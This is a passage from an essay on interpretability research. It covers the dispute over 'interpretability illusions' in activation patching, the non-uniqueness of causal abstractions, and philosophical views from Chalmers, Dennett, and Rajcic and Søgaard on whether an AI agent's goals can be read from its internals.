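In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the internal layer, most of the effect depends on activity that isn't passed on to later parts of the network, and patching the whole layer slightly increases the preference for the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers. They suggest that ROME, the technique for editing stored facts, may work the same way, which would explain why it succeeds in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

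Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects genuine routes. The third neuron is the only route the toy network really uses. When they removed the disconnected part from its direction, the patch changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by that test this route would be an illusion. They also note that the patch in GPT-2's internal layer changed the predicted name only about 4 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

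The reply's deeper objection is that a network can compute the same thing in more than one way at once. The expression *x* − *x* + *x* copies *x*, and either positive term could be called the copy. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the toy network's coordinates swaps the supposed illusion and the genuine route. They also describe an alternative view in which the internal layer contains two active signals that normally cancel out, but they consider it unlikely that nearly every such layer would contain such a pair. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

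The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but it doesn't explain away the bottom row of the table. Whether the layer is idle or contains signals that cancel out, it normally contributes little to the choice of name. Likewise, an engineer might redirect an agent by editing a part of the network that had never directed its behavior. The edit's success wouldn't show what the agent had been pursuing before.

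### Restrictions that might leave one account

Researchers could reasonably require the map to be linear, because each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum and can therefore use linearly stored information in one step. In the 410-million-weight model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability during training, while the complex maps were nearly perfect throughout. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also supply some of the answer. Other studies have found information that networks store in non-linear ways. How well a linear map works is therefore a fact about the network, but the interpreter decides whether to exclude every other map, and Sutter and colleagues recommend making that decision case by case.

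Preferring the simplest account raises a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In their experiments, preferring simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one. Still, we can learn something about a network from how complex a map must be to reach a given accuracy. Early in the training of the 410-million-weight model, only the more complex maps fitted well, but by the end, maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly. The curve of accuracy against complexity is a fact about the model, but the interpreter chooses how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and researchers who use probes never agreed on how to choose.

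Testing on new inputs is better at exposing a map that works like a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. The network and the map together determine the result of such a test, but someone has to decide which inputs count as new. Passing the test also isn't enough to establish an interpretation. The direction in GPT-2's internal layer, for example, kept its effect with new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. The staircase network has only four basic inputs, so there is hardly anything new to test it on.

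Researchers could also require one map to predict the results of many edits together. This alone adds nothing if the map can be arbitrarily complex, because the theorem already covers edits to several variables at once. The test becomes much harder to pass if researchers fix the map first and then predict the results of edits they did not use to build it. In the staircase network, they could combine one first-layer value from a run with both switches up with another from a run with both down. No switch setting produces this combination, so labels that agree on every ordinary input could predict different results for it.

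The network's response to such an edit doesn't depend on the interpreter's labels. But the interpreter does decide how far an edit may push the network from its normal operation, and going too far may activate pathways it doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, for example by showing that changing them makes no difference. This would expose an explanation that describes one working circuit but omits a second that does the same job.

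### Which differences change what the agent wants?

These results are about mechanisms, and two different accounts of a mechanism may imply the same goal. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, one analyst might say that the mouse's network works out a route from the mouse to the cheese, and another that it works backwards from the cheese. If both accounts passed every test, the mechanism would not be identifiable, but the mouse's goal would still be to reach the cheese.

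Some explanations differ even less. Two may be identical except that the labels 0 and 1 are swapped throughout, which Méloux and colleagues did not count as a new explanation, or they may find the same algorithm in different neurons. The location might matter to an engineer choosing what to edit, but it doesn't affect what we conclude the agent is trying to do. The count of 45,543 labelled circuits is therefore not a count of different goals.

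Conversely, a single agreed mechanism may not determine the agent's goal. For example, the three accounts of why the Sokoban network takes short paths describe the same mechanism but attribute different values to the agent. Stricter tests that left only one possible circuit would not rule out any of the three accounts.

The same is true of the mouse that hates cheese and plans badly. Any map that fits the ordinary account of the mouse also fits this account, however simple the map is and however many inputs and edits its predictions cover.

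The problem is worse if there is no limit on the map. If a planner-reward pair from Armstrong and Mindermann can be written as an algorithm that meets the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, there is a map under which the network appears to implement that algorithm. The pair would then fit both the agent's behaviour and the results of swaps inside the network.

A difference between two accounts of what an agent wants matters if they would lead us to help it in different ways, or if they imply different behaviour after a better planner takes over its goal. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view, on which a unique explanation is unnecessary if the available ones allow people to predict and control the system. That would be enough for an engineer who only needs to send the mouse to a new square, but someone deciding whether to bring the mouse cheese or take it away needs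 to know what the mouse wants.

### Is there a fact about the goal to discover?

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about which account is correct when two such accounts fit all the evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They start from MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. If a mouse's cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every move is equally good, and random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller describes its choices.

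Their more general argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or to have cheese now and eat it later. Each description could be divided further. They also don't think that looking inside the system will always help, because a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese even though it recognises cheese only as something yellow. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits someone's model of it.

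Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that a network doesn't store its goal directly and that very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports the broader conclusion, since the probes may have been unable to decode the weights. Testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned.

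The best reply to their main argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but people who agree on that should all get the same figure. Likewise, once researchers specify the candidate goals, the planner and the test situations, there is a fact about how well each goal predicts the agent's behaviour. They can also answer many of the finer questions by experiment, for example by offering the mouse a yellow block.

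This reply works for questions that some test could settle, but not for the Sokoban accounts or the mouse that hates cheese. Those disagreements are about which part to call the planner, which is one of the things researchers would have to specify in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful tools if researchers state the assumptions, but propose watching agents interact in realistic simulations instead of looking for an inner goal.

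Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful about reading goals from a system's internal workings. He proposes "thought logging", which would turn a system's computations into a running list of propositional attitudes. These are stances towards a statement, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a queen move has an 80 percent chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move.

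Chalmers argues that a list of a network's active concepts doesn't show what the network believes or wants. A system that represents a war may believe that a war has started or may be trying to start one, and people would need to know which. He builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out his beliefs and desires from those facts. Researchers are almost in that position with an artificial network.

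They would also need a theory of content, which explains what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. According to Chalmers, most such theories use one or both of two principles. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a neuron that responds to edges represents edges. The second is that a state's meaning depends on how the system uses it. A classic version of the second is that, roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

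With that principle, Chalmers has a good answer to the example of the mouse that hates cheese. The mouse has accurate beliefs and acts in ways that bring it to the cheese, so it wants the cheese. A critic could object that the principle is only a convention, since nothing in the weights requires it. Chalmers can reply that the link between belief, desire and action is probably part of what those words mean. Someone who says the mouse wants to avoid the cheese, even though it skilfully reaches it every time, may be misusing the word "wants".

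A more serious objection is that the two principles can support different interpretations of the same state. Channel 55 carries information about where the cheese is, which suggests a belief, but the mouse uses it to choose where to go, which suggests a goal. A theory of content would need a way to weigh the two principles. Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave many meanings undetermined, and that nobody has a complete theory yet. He also says that current probing methods suit states like beliefs and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

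Content may also depend on things outside the network. Chalmers describes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of two people who are alike inside but live on different planets. What each calls "water" is a different substance, so their thoughts are about different things. On this view, nobody could work out all of a network's content from its weights and activations alone. Chalmers suggests either using facts about the environment as well, or considering only the part of a thought's content that depends on the inside, such as "the clear liquid around here".

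Dennett, whose intentional stance Armstrong compared with his own view, holds that a system has a goal if treating it as a mostly rational agent with that goal is a good way to predict what it does. He therefore doesn't expect to find a separate part that holds the goal. People adopt this stance when a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or its design. The pattern they rely on is real because it lets them predict what would otherwise take a huge amount of calculation. Someone who knows that the mouse tends to seek cheese can predict much of its route in a new maze without using any of its weights.

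On this view, most of Méloux and colleagues' results pose no problem for questions about goals. Two networks with different circuits can share a goal if the same pattern predicts what both do, and a network can have a goal even if it is spread across so many weights that no edit could isolate it. The view also allows some descriptions to be better than others. Describing the mouse as having two goals, the cheese and the corner, captures the pattern better than describing it as having only the cheese as a goal.

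Critics can point out that several patterns may predict a network's behavior equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this and argue that anyone who takes Dennett's approach must stop claiming to measure an objective property. Dennett's assumption that agents are mostly rational rules out the mouse that hates cheese, since that mouse would have to be perfectly bad at planning, but it doesn't help us choose between the three accounts of the Sokoban network, which all describe a fairly competent agent. A defender can answer that when patterns tie, there is no further fact about what the network values. If someone moved its goal to a better planner, the result would be a new system with a pattern of its own.

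That answer is consistent, but it doesn't tell someone who wants to move the goal what to move, because the three accounts disagree about that. Chalmers places Dennett among the philosophers who interpret agents from behaviour, and says this tradition has gradually lost favour to approaches that also use internal facts. A researcher could extend Dennett's idea by asking which description best predicts the results of edits as well as ordinary behaviour. This test would favour a description in which the mouse heads for a marked square, rather than the greedy account, without assuming that the mark itself is the goal.
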